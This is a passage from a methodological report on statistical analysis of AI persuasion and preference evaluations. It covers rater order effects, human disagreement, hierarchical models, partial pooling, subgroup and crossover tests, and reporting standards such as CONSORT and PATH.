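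### When a model's choices cancel out

Language models can also act as raters, judging which of two responses is better or which of two outcomes they prefer. Their choices may depend on which option comes first. Evaluators often present each pair in both orders and average the results, but the average can't distinguish a model with no preference from one that responds only to position:

| Model's behaviour | Chooses A when A is first | Chooses A when A is second | Average |
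|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always chooses the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Averaging the results from both orders prevents either option from gaining an unfair advantage from its position. The evaluator should still report the results for each order, or at least how often reversing the order changed the choice.

*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) shows how the treatment of ties can affect measures of agreement. Two models compared research ideas in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if each idea won once. GPT-5.6 Sol's verdict matched the human verdict in 63.7% of cases and did not contradict it in 90.0%. The second figure counts a tie as compatible with either choice. By that measure, a model that always chose the first option would never contradict anyone, because all its verdicts would be ties.

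Averages can also hide the effect of a question's wording. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had models play a pirate who receives part of a shared treasure. Some versions asked whether the share was acceptable, and others asked whether the pirate wanted to swap with someone else. When the models knew everyone's share, those whose reasoning the researchers examined tended to consider fairness under the first wording and their own gain under the second. If a model accepted 90% of shares under one wording and 10% under the other, the average of 50% would suggest a neutral attitude but would not describe its answers to either question.

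Wording affects people's choices too, so a model's choices need to be compared with people's. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between human annotators from .81 to .72, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Matching the majority and matching each person

Models tend to agree with people most where people agree with one another. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 annotation studies with language models. The reliability of human annotators averaged .61 in the seven studies where it was highest and .28 in the other seven. For all but the oldest model, agreement with people ranged from .47 to .64 in the first group and from .29 to .44 in the second. Low agreement with people is therefore not always a fault in the model, since no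 single answer can match people who disagree.

Models may fail to reflect disagreement between people. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and asked ten people which action was better in each. They then asked 25 models for advice on each dilemma 20 times. When people were evenly divided, over 90% of a typical model's answers still recommended the same action.

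That comparison is not quite fair, because each person answered only once. A single person asked 20 times might also have given nearly the same advice every time. Taubenfeld and colleagues made a closer comparison by taking one answer from each of ten models made by different developers. Even on the dilemmas that divided people evenly, the majority answer came from at least 83% of the models on average. Ten answers drawn at random from an evenly divided population would have an average majority of only about 62%. However, the models were instructed to recommend a single action, and they might have presented both sides in ordinary use.

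Sampling only ten people also makes some dilemmas look more divisive than they are. If 70% of people favour an action, a random group of ten will split five to five about 10% of the time. This may explain some of the difference between models and people, but probably not most of it.

In 15% to 20% of the dilemmas where at least eight of the ten people agreed, some leading models favoured the opposite action, and smaller models did so more often. An average over all the dilemmas would mix these cases with ones where people were divided and neither action was clearly right.

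Han and colleagues measured two kinds of match with human answers. Suppose three of four people accept a share and one rejects it. A model that always accepts matches the most common answer, so it scores 100% on that question by the first measure. By the second, which compares it with each person, it scores 75%. The two measures gave noticeably different results across 150 participants, who each answered ten questions:

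| Model | Matched the most common human answer | Matched each person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 81.9% | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 81.7% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.3% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.0% | 55.1% |

Phi-4-14B and DeepSeek-70B score almost the same on the first measure but nearly five points apart on the second. The first measure is also less reliable than it looks, because each question had only about four human answers. If 60% of people would accept a share, four randomly chosen people would split evenly 35% of the time, and a majority of them would reject it 18% of the time.

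Han and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on the human answers. The models improved mainly by giving the most common answer more often, without reproducing the full range of judgements. They also lacked some rarer human behaviour. In the swapping version, some people accepted a trade that helped another pirate but left them worse off, while the models almost never did.

### Ways to account for disagreement

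A simple extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives each rater a number for how reliably they choose the stronger response. This reduces the influence of careless raters, but the model usually assumes that everyone has the same preferences. If it rates A as stronger, a rater who consistently prefers B would look unreliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, criticises using a single number for each rater in every context. Someone may judge computer code carefully and poems almost at random.

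Distributional reward models instead estimate a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one on a mixture of votes for helpful responses and votes for harmless ones, without labeling which were which. They tested it on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of cases. The distributional model did so in 32% when they compared average scores, but in only 13% when they compared scores near the bottom of each response's range. It was about two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model at predicting which response people found more helpful.

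In that experiment, the conflict was between two sets of instructions, not between groups of people. Using the bottom of the range might protect a minority that finds a response harmful, but it could also reject a response that a minority badly needs. A wide range shows that votes conflict, but not who cast them. With one anonymous vote per person, it may not even show whether they conflict because of different values or careless answers.

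Group-specific models estimate preferences separately for each recorded group. Agarwal and colleagues trained models for particular countries, and evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged these models' responses more typical of national values than those of the comparison models. The evaluators did not say which responses they personally preferred, and a national model only replaces a global average with a national one, so it could still suit many people in the country badly. Dividing people into smaller groups reduces this problem but leaves fewer votes for each estimate, so researchers may need partial pooling.

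Worst-group methods such as MaxMin-RLHF train a model to do as well as possible for the least satisfied group. Suppose one response scores 80 with 98% of users and 40 with a group that makes up the other 2%, while another scores 45 with everyone. The first response has the higher average, but the worst-group rule selects the second, which scores 35 points lower with 98% of users. Whether that is fair depends partly on whether scores mean the same thing in both groups, which preference comparisons alone cannot establish. Errors in small groups also matter more under this rule, because a group can have the lowest estimated score by chance.

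*Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the broader objection that a method can take diverse preferences into account and still reduce several acceptable responses to one target. If some people want religious comfort after a death and others want secular advice, a compromise between the two may suit neither group. A chatbot could instead ask what kind of support the person wants.

Personalisation avoids a compromise by giving different people different responses, but it requires a lot of information about each person. The median participant made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. If a developer used these comparisons to estimate how often someone prefers the longer response, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points in PRISM and 12 in Community Alignment. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should first check whether a person has a stable preference to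 learn. Otherwise the chatbot may adapt to a passing mood or the wording of a question.

People do not always like the result, either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants given responses that used personal information where relevant preferred them 38.7% of the time and preferred the impersonal versions 41.9% of the time. This near-tie hid opposite results for different models:

| Model that wrote both responses | Preferred personalised | Preferred impersonal | Tie |
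|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |

The researchers chose the model at random for each question, so differences between the participants are unlikely to explain a reversal this large. Instructions to use personal information as much as possible made personalised responses less popular overall.

Someone may prefer a response that is bad for them. In the training experiment by Williams and colleagues, some users rewarded harmful advice, and modeling their preferences more accurately would have made the problem worse.

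## Telling real differences between people from noise with hierarchical models

When someone's rating falls after a conversation with a chatbot, the chatbot may have made them agree less with its position, or they may have answered a little differently the second time by chance. A hierarchical model helps researchers separate these explanations by estimating both the overall effect and how much it varies between people, items and groups. The model works from raw answers instead of averages, so it can account for differences between people and between items at the same time (Rouder, Morey and Pratte, 2015).

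### A model of a single answer

Let Y_ij be person i's rating of topic j. Let T_ij be 1 if the person had a persuasive conversation about that topic and 0 if they did not. Then

Y_ij = μ + p_i + t_j + T_ij · (β + b_i + c_j + d_ij) + e_ij

The terms in brackets add up to the effect of the conversation on this person's rating of this topic.

| Term | Meaning | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
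| μ, baseline | Average rating without persuasion | A control group |
| p_i, person | How much higher this person rates things in general | Several untreated ratings per person |
| t_j, topic | How much higher people rate this topic | Several untreated people per topic |
| β, average effect | Mean effect over people and topics | Random assignment |
| c_j, topic deviation | How much more persuadable this topic is | Treated and untreated people on each topic |
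| b_i, person deviation | How much more persuadable this person is | Several topics per person in each condition |
| d_ij, person-by-topic deviation | This person's particular reaction to persuasion on this topic | Repeated ratings of the same topic by the same person in each condition |
| e_ij, noise | Change between repeated answers | Repeated ratings in the same condition |

Suppose the baseline is 50, one person usually answers 4 points higher than others, and people usually rate this topic 6 points lower than other topics. The average effect is +5. This person is 2 points more persuadable than average and the topic is 1 point less so, but the person reacts to this topic 9 points worse than those figures predict. With 3 points of noise, the answer is

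50 + 4 − 6 + (5 + 2 − 1 − 9) + 3 = 48.

The conversation lowered this rating by 3 points, although the same person would gain 7 points on an average topic.

The model constrains its estimates of the deviations. It usually assumes that the person deviations follow a bell curve centred on zero, and it estimates the standard deviation of that curve. It treats the other deviations the same way.

Hackenburg and colleagues assigned each participant a single political issue. We can estimate the average effect and the topic deviations from that design, but b_i, d_ij and e_ij remain mixed in one number per person. If each participant discussed several topics, as in the design described earlier, we could also estimate the person deviations, b_i. Separating d_ij from the noise, e_ij, would take repeated conversations on the same topic, which is difficult because the effects of one conversation carry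 over into the next.

The equation leaves out differences in people's stable views on particular topics, which Ahn and colleagues found to be large in survey data. Without another term, the model would count these differences as noise. Persuasion researchers usually deal with this by asking participants for a rating before the conversation and including it in the model.

Researchers often fit a simpler version of this model. The main model in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* let average outcomes differ between petitions, which corresponds to t_j, but estimated one effect of conversation for all of them. The researchers also repeated the analysis leaving out one petition at a time to check whether a single petition drove the result. Including topic deviations in the model would widen the margin of error for claims about new petitions. If true effects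 varied between petitions with a standard deviation of 3 points, using only eight petitions would add about 1.1 points of standard error (3/√8), however many people took part.

### From a spread to a share of people

Once a model has estimated the average effect β and the standard deviation τ of individual effects, a bell curve gives the share of people with a negative effect. It is Φ(−β/τ), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. With an average effect of 5 points:

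| Standard deviation of individual effects | Below zero, bell curve | Lose more than 5 points, bell curve | Below zero, any shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% | Almost nobody | 0% to 14% |
| 5 | 16% | 2% | 0% to 50% |
| 10 | 31% | 16% | 0% to 80% |

The last column doesn't assume a bell curve. The average and standard deviation alone allow the share of people who lose to be anything from zero up to τ²/(τ² + β²). With an average gain of 5 points and a standard deviation of 5, half of the people could gain 10 points and the other half nothing, so nobody would lose. Or 10% of people could lose 10 points each while everyone else gains 6.7. In that second case, a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation would overstate the share who lose (16% instead of 10%) and badly understate the share who lose 10 points or more (about 0.1% instead of 10%).

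The split system from the first section moved 60% of people up by 15 points and 40% down by 10. A bell curve implies that 34% of people lose, which is fairly close to the actual 40%, but it puts only 11% of people at −10 or lower, although the actual share is also 40%.

The share of people with a negative effect also depends on whether each person's effect is averaged over topics or taken from one topic. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 points for person deviations and 4 points for person-by-topic deviations. About 5% of people would have a negative effect on average over many topics. On a typical topic, the combined standard deviation is 5 points, so 16% would have a negative effect.

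Estimates of the spread, τ, are often imprecise, which makes the estimated share of people with a reversed effect imprecise too. Vuorre, Kay and Bolger (2026), in *Communicating causal effect heterogeneity*, reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether positive and negative words described them. Most people accepted positive words faster. The best estimates of the average and the spread implied that about 10% of the population would do the opposite. The researchers then used a Bayesian model, which produces thousands of pairs of plausible values for the average and the spread. The first six pairs they print alone imply shares from under 5% to over 12%. Reporting only the 10% figure would hide this uncertainty.

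Vuorre and colleagues also mention a rule of thumb that variation deserves attention when the standard deviation is at least a quarter of the average effect. At exactly a quarter, if effects follow a bell curve, only about 3 people in 100,000 have an effect in the opposite direction from the average, so variation can be noteworthy even when almost no one's effect is reversed.

### Partial pooling

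A study with many topics will have some extreme estimates by chance. Partial pooling pulls each estimate towards the overall mean, and pulls imprecise estimates further:

pooled estimate = w · topic estimate + (1 − w) · overall mean, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here τ is the true standard deviation between topics and s is the standard error of the topic's own estimate. Suppose the overall mean is 7.4 points, the true spread between topics is 3, and one topic has an estimate of −10 with a standard error of 8. Then w is 9/(9 + 64), or about 0.12, and the pooled estimate is

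0.12 × (−10) + 0.88 × 7.4 ≈ +5.3.

This negative result is probably mostly error, because a true effect of −10 would be almost six standard deviations below the mean of the topics, while an error of 15 points is only about two standard errors. A moderately low true effect measured with a large error is much more likely than an extreme true effect measured accurately. The estimate still raises the topic's probability of having a negative effect under the model from 0.7% to about 3%.

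If better data reduced the standard error to 2 points, the pooled estimate would be −4.6. With the original standard error but a larger true spread (τ) of 10, it would be about −3.2. Researchers therefore need a reasonable estimate of τ, which usually requires more than a handful of topics.

Partial pooling can also hide real harm. The calculation assumes that nothing known in advance distinguishes this topic from the others. If the topic were suicide and the others were tax policies, pulling its estimate towards theirs would be hard to justify. An evaluator could give such topics their own mean in the model, publish the unpooled estimates next to the pooled ones, and collect more data wherever a harmful effect remains plausible.

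### A cautionary reanalysis

An unsigned reanalysis posted online shows what can go wrong without pooling. It uses data from the second and third experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues to estimate a separate effect for each of 598 political issues. The mean is 7.4 points, but the estimates range from −11.7 to +37.6, and 50 are negative. Its conclusion is that the conversations backfired on about one issue in twelve.

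An issue needed only 20 treated participants and three control participants to qualify for the analysis. The reanalysis lists the 20 lowest estimates, and all of them come from issues with three to six control participants. One unusual person could move the average of a group that small by several points.

We can roughly calculate how many negative estimates chance would produce. Suppose a typical issue had 60 treated participants and four controls, and ratings changed with a standard deviation of 16.5 points among the treated (about what the reanalysis reports) and 9 points among the controls. The standard error for an issue would then be about 5 points. Even if the conversations had exactly the same effect of +7.4 on every issue, about 41 of the 598 estimates would be negative.

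The reported standard deviation of 6.2 points between issues must therefore come largely from sampling noise. Because independent variances add, removing noise of 5 points would leave a true standard deviation of about 3.6 (√(6.17² − 5²)). If the true effects follow a bell curve with that spread, about 12 issues would have negative effects. Partial pooling would move the lowest estimate, for keeping a guarantee on state pension increases, from −11.7 to about +1. The true effect for that issue could still be negative, but four control participants are too few to tell. The highest estimate, +37.6 for a higher inheritance tax threshold, relied on five controls and deserves similar suspicion.

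People can easily find explanations for noise. The reanalysis suggests that the conversations failed on topics where people had deep moral commitments or strong personal experience, such as the monarchy and faith-based adoption agencies. But that explanation doesn't obviously fit the topic with the third-lowest estimate, which was funding for local radio stations.

The reanalysis also reports a "backlash rate", the share of people whose rating moved against the AI's position, which averages about 20%. For science and technology funding in schools, the estimated effect is +10.8 points and the backlash rate is 36%, which the reanalysis presents as evidence that more than a third of people moved the opposite way.

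These raw declines mix noise, regression to the mean, and possibly real backlash, and one person's before-and-after change isn't enough to tell which caused their decline. If every participant truly moved up by 7.4 points and the noise in rating changes had a standard deviation of 9, about 20% of ratings would still fall. Regression to the mean adds to the declines among people who start high, but only by about 2 points for someone who first answers 95, if the average is 60 and the two ratings correlate at .94.

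Researchers need the control group for comparison. If nothing persuades its members and the noise is symmetric, about half of those whose ratings change will give a lower one, so a 20% rate of decline in the treated group could be a sign of successful persuasion. Large falls are more informative. If 5% of treated people and 1% of controls dropped by more than 20 points, the bounds Kallus derived for ratings imply that the conversations lowered the ratings of at least 4% of people, apart from sampling error. With three to six controls per issue, researchers would have to combine many issues to make that comparison.

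The reanalysis also claims that who a person is matters far more than which issue they discuss, because changes vary more within issues than between them. This doesn't follow. Each person discussed one issue, so in the model the variation within an issue combines person deviations, person-by-topic deviations and noise.

### Tests for a change of sign

A difference between two subgroup effects may mean only that one group gained more than the other. In 1985, the statisticians Gail and Simon published a test for the stronger claim that a treatment helps some groups and harms others. They called this a qualitative or crossover interaction. The test's null hypothesis is that all nonzero true effects have the same sign.

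The test divides each subgroup's estimate by its standard error, squares the result, and adds up the squares separately for positive and negative estimates. The test statistic is the smaller of the two sums. It is large only if there is solid evidence that some subgroups have positive effects and others have negative ones.

Suppose a chatbot's effect is +15 points among people who trust doctors and −6 among people who don't, both with a standard error of 4. Dividing each effect by its standard error and squaring the result gives 14.1 and 2.25. With two subgroups, the smaller value must exceed 2.71 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test does not establish a reversal. But the 21-point difference between the groups is 3.7 times its standard error. This is strong evidence that the effects differ and only weak evidence that the chatbot harms anyone's beliefs.

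With more subgroups, more negative estimates arise by chance, so the threshold rises, reaching about 6.5 for five subgroups. *A comparison of the power of two tests for qualitative interactions* (Piantadosi and Gail, 1993) compares this test with a range test, which relies mainly on the most extreme results. One would expect the range test to do better when a treatment harms a single subgroup, and the first test, which adds up the evidence, to do better when the treatment harms several.

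Readers can often run the Gail–Simon test themselves, because software such as Held's *gailSimon* needs only the estimate and standard error for each subgroup.

### Does everyone respond in the same direction?

Psychologists have developed a related test for individuals, using experiments in which each person completes many trials. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink colour of a word and are usually slower if the word names a different colour. Rouder and Haaf (2021), in *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?*, ask whether everybody truly shows this effect or some people show the reverse.

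Counting the people whose measured effect is negative would be misleading. A person's response times vary from trial to trial by about 200 milliseconds. Even with 100 trials in each condition, one person's measured effect has a standard error of 28 milliseconds, while a typical average effect is about 50 milliseconds. If everyone had a true effect of 50 milliseconds, almost 4% of people would still appear to have a negative one.

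Rouder and Haaf compare three hierarchical models. One gives everyone the same effect, another lets effects vary but keeps them all positive, and the third also allows negative effects. A Bayes factor measures how much better one model predicted the data than another. In one Stroop dataset, nine of 121 people had negative measured effects, but the model with only positive effects predicted the data about six times as well as the model that allowed negative ones.

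The same method can also give strong evidence that some people reverse the average effect without reliably identifying who they are. In an experiment where 58 people judged which way a pattern tilted, they responded to slight rightward tilts 85 milliseconds faster on average. The data favored, by a factor of about 1,700, a model that allowed some people to have the opposite bias over one that ruled this out. But only six people were more likely than not to have the opposite bias, and the odds reached 10 to 1 for only one of them.

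An example closer to persuasion is people's tendency to judge a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before. Rouder and Haaf describe a study in which Schnuerch and co-authors used hierarchical models and concluded that a minority of people trust repeated statements less. An average would show only that repetition makes statements more believable.

Some people may also be unaffected. *Some do and some don't?* (Haaf and Rouder, 2018) analysed a Stroop experiment with words on the left or right of a screen, in which ten of 38 people had negative measured effects. The best model included no negative effects and divided people into those with a positive effect and those with none. But the evidence for this model was weak and depended on how large an effect the researchers had expected.

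These tests use bell curves too. Haaf and Rouder simulated populations made up of separate groups with positive, negative and sometimes zero effects, and the bell-curve model usually still detected that some effects were negative. A bell curve may therefore be good enough to test whether reversals exist, even when it poorly estimates how common or how large they are. *A note on the normality assumption for Bayesian models of constraint* addresses another common criticism, that the models assume the responses themselves follow a bell curve. Haaf and Rouder cite simulations in which skewed response times caused few problems. Opinion ratings clustered near 0 or 100 are harder to handle.

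Rouder and Haaf recommend about 100 trials per person in each condition. People are unlikely to hold 100 political conversations for a study, but persuasion effects are larger relative to their noise, so fewer are needed. If rating changes have noise of 9 points, matching the relative precision of 100 Stroop trials would take about 21 topics per condition for an average effect of 5 points, and about six for an average effect of 9.4 points. Person-by-topic deviations would raise both numbers.

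Hedge (2021) agrees in *Qualitative Individual Differences are Useful, but Reliability Should be Assessed* that the question is worth asking, but warns that researchers who use a hierarchical model still need to assess reliability. For instance, someone who plans to warn or protect particular users should first check that the model would pick out the same people if the study were repeated.

### Searching for groups with causal forests

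The tests for subgroups require researchers to name the groups in advance, whereas causal forests, which Lin and colleagues used in their election experiments, search the data for them. Each tree splits a random sample of participants in two, using the characteristic and cut-off, such as age above 50, that best separate larger effects from smaller ones. It then splits each of those groups again. The usual version estimates the effect in each final group from different participants, so chance patterns that influenced the choice of groups don't also influence the estimates.

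One such tree is unstable, so the forest combines thousands. To predict the effect for a new person, it compares treated and untreated participants who often fall into the same groups as that person. The prediction is still an average effect for people with similar recorded characteristics.

A held-out check tests whether the differences predicted by the forest are real. Researchers train the forest on half of the participants and use it to rank the other half by predicted effect. They then compare treated and untreated people within a group such as the lowest fifth. If the forest predicted an effect of −4 for this fifth and the comparison gives −4 with a standard error of 1.5, the reversal is probably real. If the comparison gives +3, the predicted harm may be noise. The comparison uses only a tenth of the participants, so the study must be large.

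Averaging a forest's predictions over a group, such as women or older people, can also be misleading. Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026) show in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* that these averages can differ systematically from the group's actual average effect, even with data from a randomised experiment. Training optimises accuracy over the whole population and smooths out some real variation, so the predictions may be less accurate for a small group. Collecting more data or including group membership as a model input does not always solve the problem.

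Persson and colleagues' test compares the average prediction for a group with the difference between its treated and untreated members. They also propose correcting part of the gap, and correcting less when the estimate of the gap is noisier, which is the same compromise as partial pooling. Replacing the prediction entirely with the experimental result would remove the bias on average but add a lot of noise for small groups.

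### Groups that intersect

Harm may fall on people who share several characteristics, such as older people who distrust doctors and live alone. Four age bands, three levels of education, three political groups and two levels of trust make 72 combinations. In a study of 2,000 people, each combination would contain about 28 people, or 14 per condition. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the estimated effect for one combination would have a standard error of more than 9 points.

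A hierarchical model can estimate all 72 together:

effect for a combination = average effect + age + education + politics + trust + deviation for the combination.

The middle four terms are deviations shared by everyone with a given characteristic, so all 500 or so people in an age band help to estimate the age term. The last term is any further deviation specific to the combination. If older people and distrustful people each respond 4 points less than average, the model predicts that people who are both will respond 8 points less. It pools the estimate for that combination towards this prediction rather than towards the population average.

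The model will estimate the last term well only for combinations with many participants. If people in a small combination are harmed in a way that their separate characteristics don't predict, the estimate will leave out most of that harm. Evaluators concerned about a particular vulnerable group should therefore recruit more people from it.

### Why interactions need so many people

Suppose researchers split N people equally between treatment and control, and ratings have a standard deviation of σ. The average effect has a standard error of 2σ/√N. If they divide the sample into two equal groups, each group's effect has a standard error √2 times as large. The interaction is the difference between the two groups' effects, so it combines both errors. Its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice that of the average effect.

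Doubling a standard error quadruples the sample needed to detect a difference of the same size. If the difference is half as large as the average effect, the sample must be 16 times as large. With a standard deviation of 25 points, an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level requires:

| What the study should detect | Total participants |
|---|---|
| Average effect of 5 points | 785 |
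| 5-point difference between two equal groups | 3,140 |
| 2.5-point difference between two equal groups | 12,560 |
| 5-point difference between 10% of people and the rest | 8,720 |

Adjusting for a rating taken before the conversation can greatly reduce these numbers. If the two ratings correlate at .94 within each condition, the study needs almost 90% fewer participants in every row, so the ratios between the rows stay the same.

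A study that is too small will miss most interactions and exaggerate the ones it finds. With 785 people and a true difference of 2.5 points between two equally sized groups, the chance of a significant result is about 11%. An estimate in the right direction would have to exceed 7 points to be significant, almost three times the true difference. Researchers who test 20 characteristics in such a study and report the significant ones will mostly publish exaggerated differences and false positives.

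### Hierarchical methods for AI evaluations

Evaluators already use hierarchical models, though mostly to measure what AI systems can do. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute. The framework groups repeated attempts by question, questions by subject, and subjects by broader domain, then partially pools estimates at each level. Luettgau and colleagues argue that this gives stable results even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, which matters when a single attempt at a task can cost hundreds of dollars.

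In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. It scored about 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Averaging over all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them tested reasoning. The hierarchical model estimated overall performance as midway between the two domains, with a wide interval. An evaluator could get the same midpoint by averaging the two domain scores, as Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge, but would lack a reliable estimate of its uncertainty. Two domains are also too few to show much about how domains vary in general, so the width of the interval must depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

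An influence evaluation could use the same structure, with participants and topics as levels and the effect of the conversation varying across both. But Luettgau and colleagues' framework treats two systems as equivalent if one system's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which would be risky in an influence evaluation. Suppose the plausible range for one chatbot's effect on accuracy is +4 to +6 points and the range for another is −10 to +20. Under this rule, the two would count as equivalent, although the second chatbot might do serious harm.

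NIST, the US standards agency, reported that hierarchical models that suit the data gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simpler methods and estimated uncertainty more efficiently (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*). The hierarchical models make more assumptions, but evaluators can check some of these, and a failed check may reveal a problem with the benchmark itself.

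*LearnLM* (2024), a study of Google's AI tutors, applied hierarchical regressions to human judgements. People playing learners talked to each system several times, and experts also assessed each one several times. Treating these ratings as independent would have made the results look more certain than they were. Repeated ratings could also show how much people differ in which tutor they prefer.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a package that uses non-Bayesian methods and focuses on means, although the paper acknowledges that Bayesian methods have advantages in small studies. The paper makes no recommendations for comparing independent samples, which it describes as uncommon in AI evaluation. But most persuasion experiments compare independent samples, because each participant takes part in only one condition.

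## Standards for analysing and reporting AI influence and preference evaluations

Medical researchers have spent decades writing rules for claims that a treatment affects some people differently from others, and AI researchers have begun to adapt those rules. Machine-learning researchers have their own practice of reporting results by group, and European law adds duties that depend on who suffers harm.

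### Guidelines for randomised trials of AI

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines for experiments that randomly assign people to use AI or go without it. According to Guideline 8, average effects can hide harm to subgroups. Under this guideline, researchers should name their subgroups and outcomes before collecting data. Its suggested subgroups are based on skill, demographics, type of task and how people use AI.

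Under Guideline 8, researchers should also test for an interaction instead of testing each group separately, because separate tests can mislead. Suppose the effect is +5 points in one group and +3 in another, both with a standard error of 2. Only the first is statistically significant, but the difference of 2 points has a standard error of 2.8, so there is no good evidence that the effects differ.

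Under Guideline 9, the fourfold sample size for interactions is a rule of thumb, and researchers should say if their study is too small for subgroup analysis.

Guideline 1 sets a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, stricter than the usual 0.05, because early studies may set precedents for the field. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the treatment had no effect. The guideline allows looser thresholds for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

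With the stricter threshold, a study needs about 70% more participants for an 80% chance of detection. Detecting an average effect of 5 points would take about 1,330 participants instead of 785, and detecting a 5-point difference between two groups of equal size would take about 5,300 instead of 3,140.

The 0.005 significance threshold is better suited to public claims that an AI system works than to searches for harm. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a harm at 0.05 has only about a 50% chance at 0.005, so a result that misses the stricter threshold is weak evidence of safety. Under Guideline 21, researchers should report all harms in each group, significant or not, which offers some protection. They should also treat a higher dropout rate in one group as a possible sign of harm.

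Guidelines 2 and 5 call for the variance of individual effects, and guideline 2 also calls for their range. Researchers can't estimate either from an ordinary trial without further assumptions. The guidelines use τ² for this variance, but in meta-analysis τ² usually means the variation between studies, so different teams may report different quantities under the same label.

*Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that the framework has not gone through systematic community review or pilot studies, and that nobody has measured whether following it improves research. Many of its parts, however, come from older standards with a longer track record.

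### Medical standards for subgroup claims

*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) updates a checklist for reporting randomised trials that first appeared in 1996. For each main outcome, researchers must report the number of people analysed, the estimated effect and its precision. For yes-or-no outcomes they must report both absolute and relative effects, so an odds ratio for changed beliefs would not be enough on its own. They must also report all harms in each group and distinguish the subgroup analyses they planned from those they added later.

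CONSORT covers reporting and makes no recommendations about design, so a trial could satisfy all 30 items and still be far too small to detect harm in any subgroup. Some evidence suggests that the checklist improves reporting. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of evaluations covering 16,604 trials, which found that journals that endorsed CONSORT published more complete information on 25 of 27 items, though those journals may have had higher standards anyway.

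Complete reporting doesn't make a subgroup claim true. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, describe a tool called ICEMAN for judging such claims. For a single trial, it has five core questions:

- Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference?
- Does earlier evidence support it?
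- Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
- Did the researchers test only a few characteristics, or allow for the number they tested?
- If the characteristic is continuous, such as age, did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs?

The user then rates the claim's credibility from very low (roughly, less than a 25% chance that the difference is real) to high (roughly, more than 75%). The p-value counts no more than the other answers. For example, the Canadian election experiment found that trust in AI mattered most, but this finding came from an exploratory search through 19 characteristics, which would count against it however small its p-value.

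Schandelmaier and colleagues admit that ICEMAN's p-value cut-offs (0.05, 0.01 and 0.005) are arbitrary. They also don't know whether highly rated claims replicate more often, because researchers rarely retest subgroup findings. ICEMAN only assesses claims that a difference exists, so a low rating does not show that groups respond alike.

Kent, Paulus and colleagues (2020), in *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement*, object to dividing patients by one characteristic at a time, because every patient has many characteristics that matter at once. They consider variation in a treatment's effect clinically important if it could change which treatment a patient should get. The same test works for AI. If a chatbot's effects are +4 points in one group and +9 in another, the release decision may not change, but it might if the effects are +4 and −4.

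PATH favours risk modelling. Researchers predict each person's risk of a bad outcome from characteristics recorded beforehand, sort people by that risk, and compare treated and untreated people at each level. Suppose a chatbot cuts the risk of overlooking a dangerous symptom by a quarter but needlessly alarms 2% of users. Among 100 users with a 40% risk, it prevents 10 errors and causes 2 false alarms. Among 100 users with a 4% risk, it prevents 1 error and causes 2 false alarms. If both mistakes are equally serious, the chatbot helps the first group and harms the second, although it reduces risk by the same proportion in both.

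PATH advises more caution with effect modelling, which searches for the characteristics that change a treatment's effect, as causal forests do. Such models can show benefits and harms even for a treatment that does nothing.

Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 65 reports that cited PATH and modelled how treatment effects varied between people. Risk models met their credibility criteria 87% of the time, compared with 32% for effect models. This gap is partly due to the scoring, because a risk model tests a single score that researchers already had reason to expect would matter, while the effect models tested a median of 17 characteristics.

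PATH is poorly suited to AI evaluations in which people may be affected in opposite ways. It recommends risk modelling mainly when a treatment works on average, and urges caution when the average effect is near zero. But opposite effects can cancel out and produce a near-zero average. Selby and colleagues found 12 reports that applied effect models to trials with no overall effect. Eleven claimed to have found varying effects, and the reviewers judged three of those claims credible. An evaluator who sees a near-zero average therefore has good reason both to look for opposite effects and to check any finding on new participants.

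### Disaggregated evaluation and model cards

In machine learning, a disaggregated evaluation reports a system's performance separately for different groups of people. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) explains why this is useful with the example of a system that is right about all 90 people in group A and wrong about all 10 in group B, but still has an overall accuracy of 90%.

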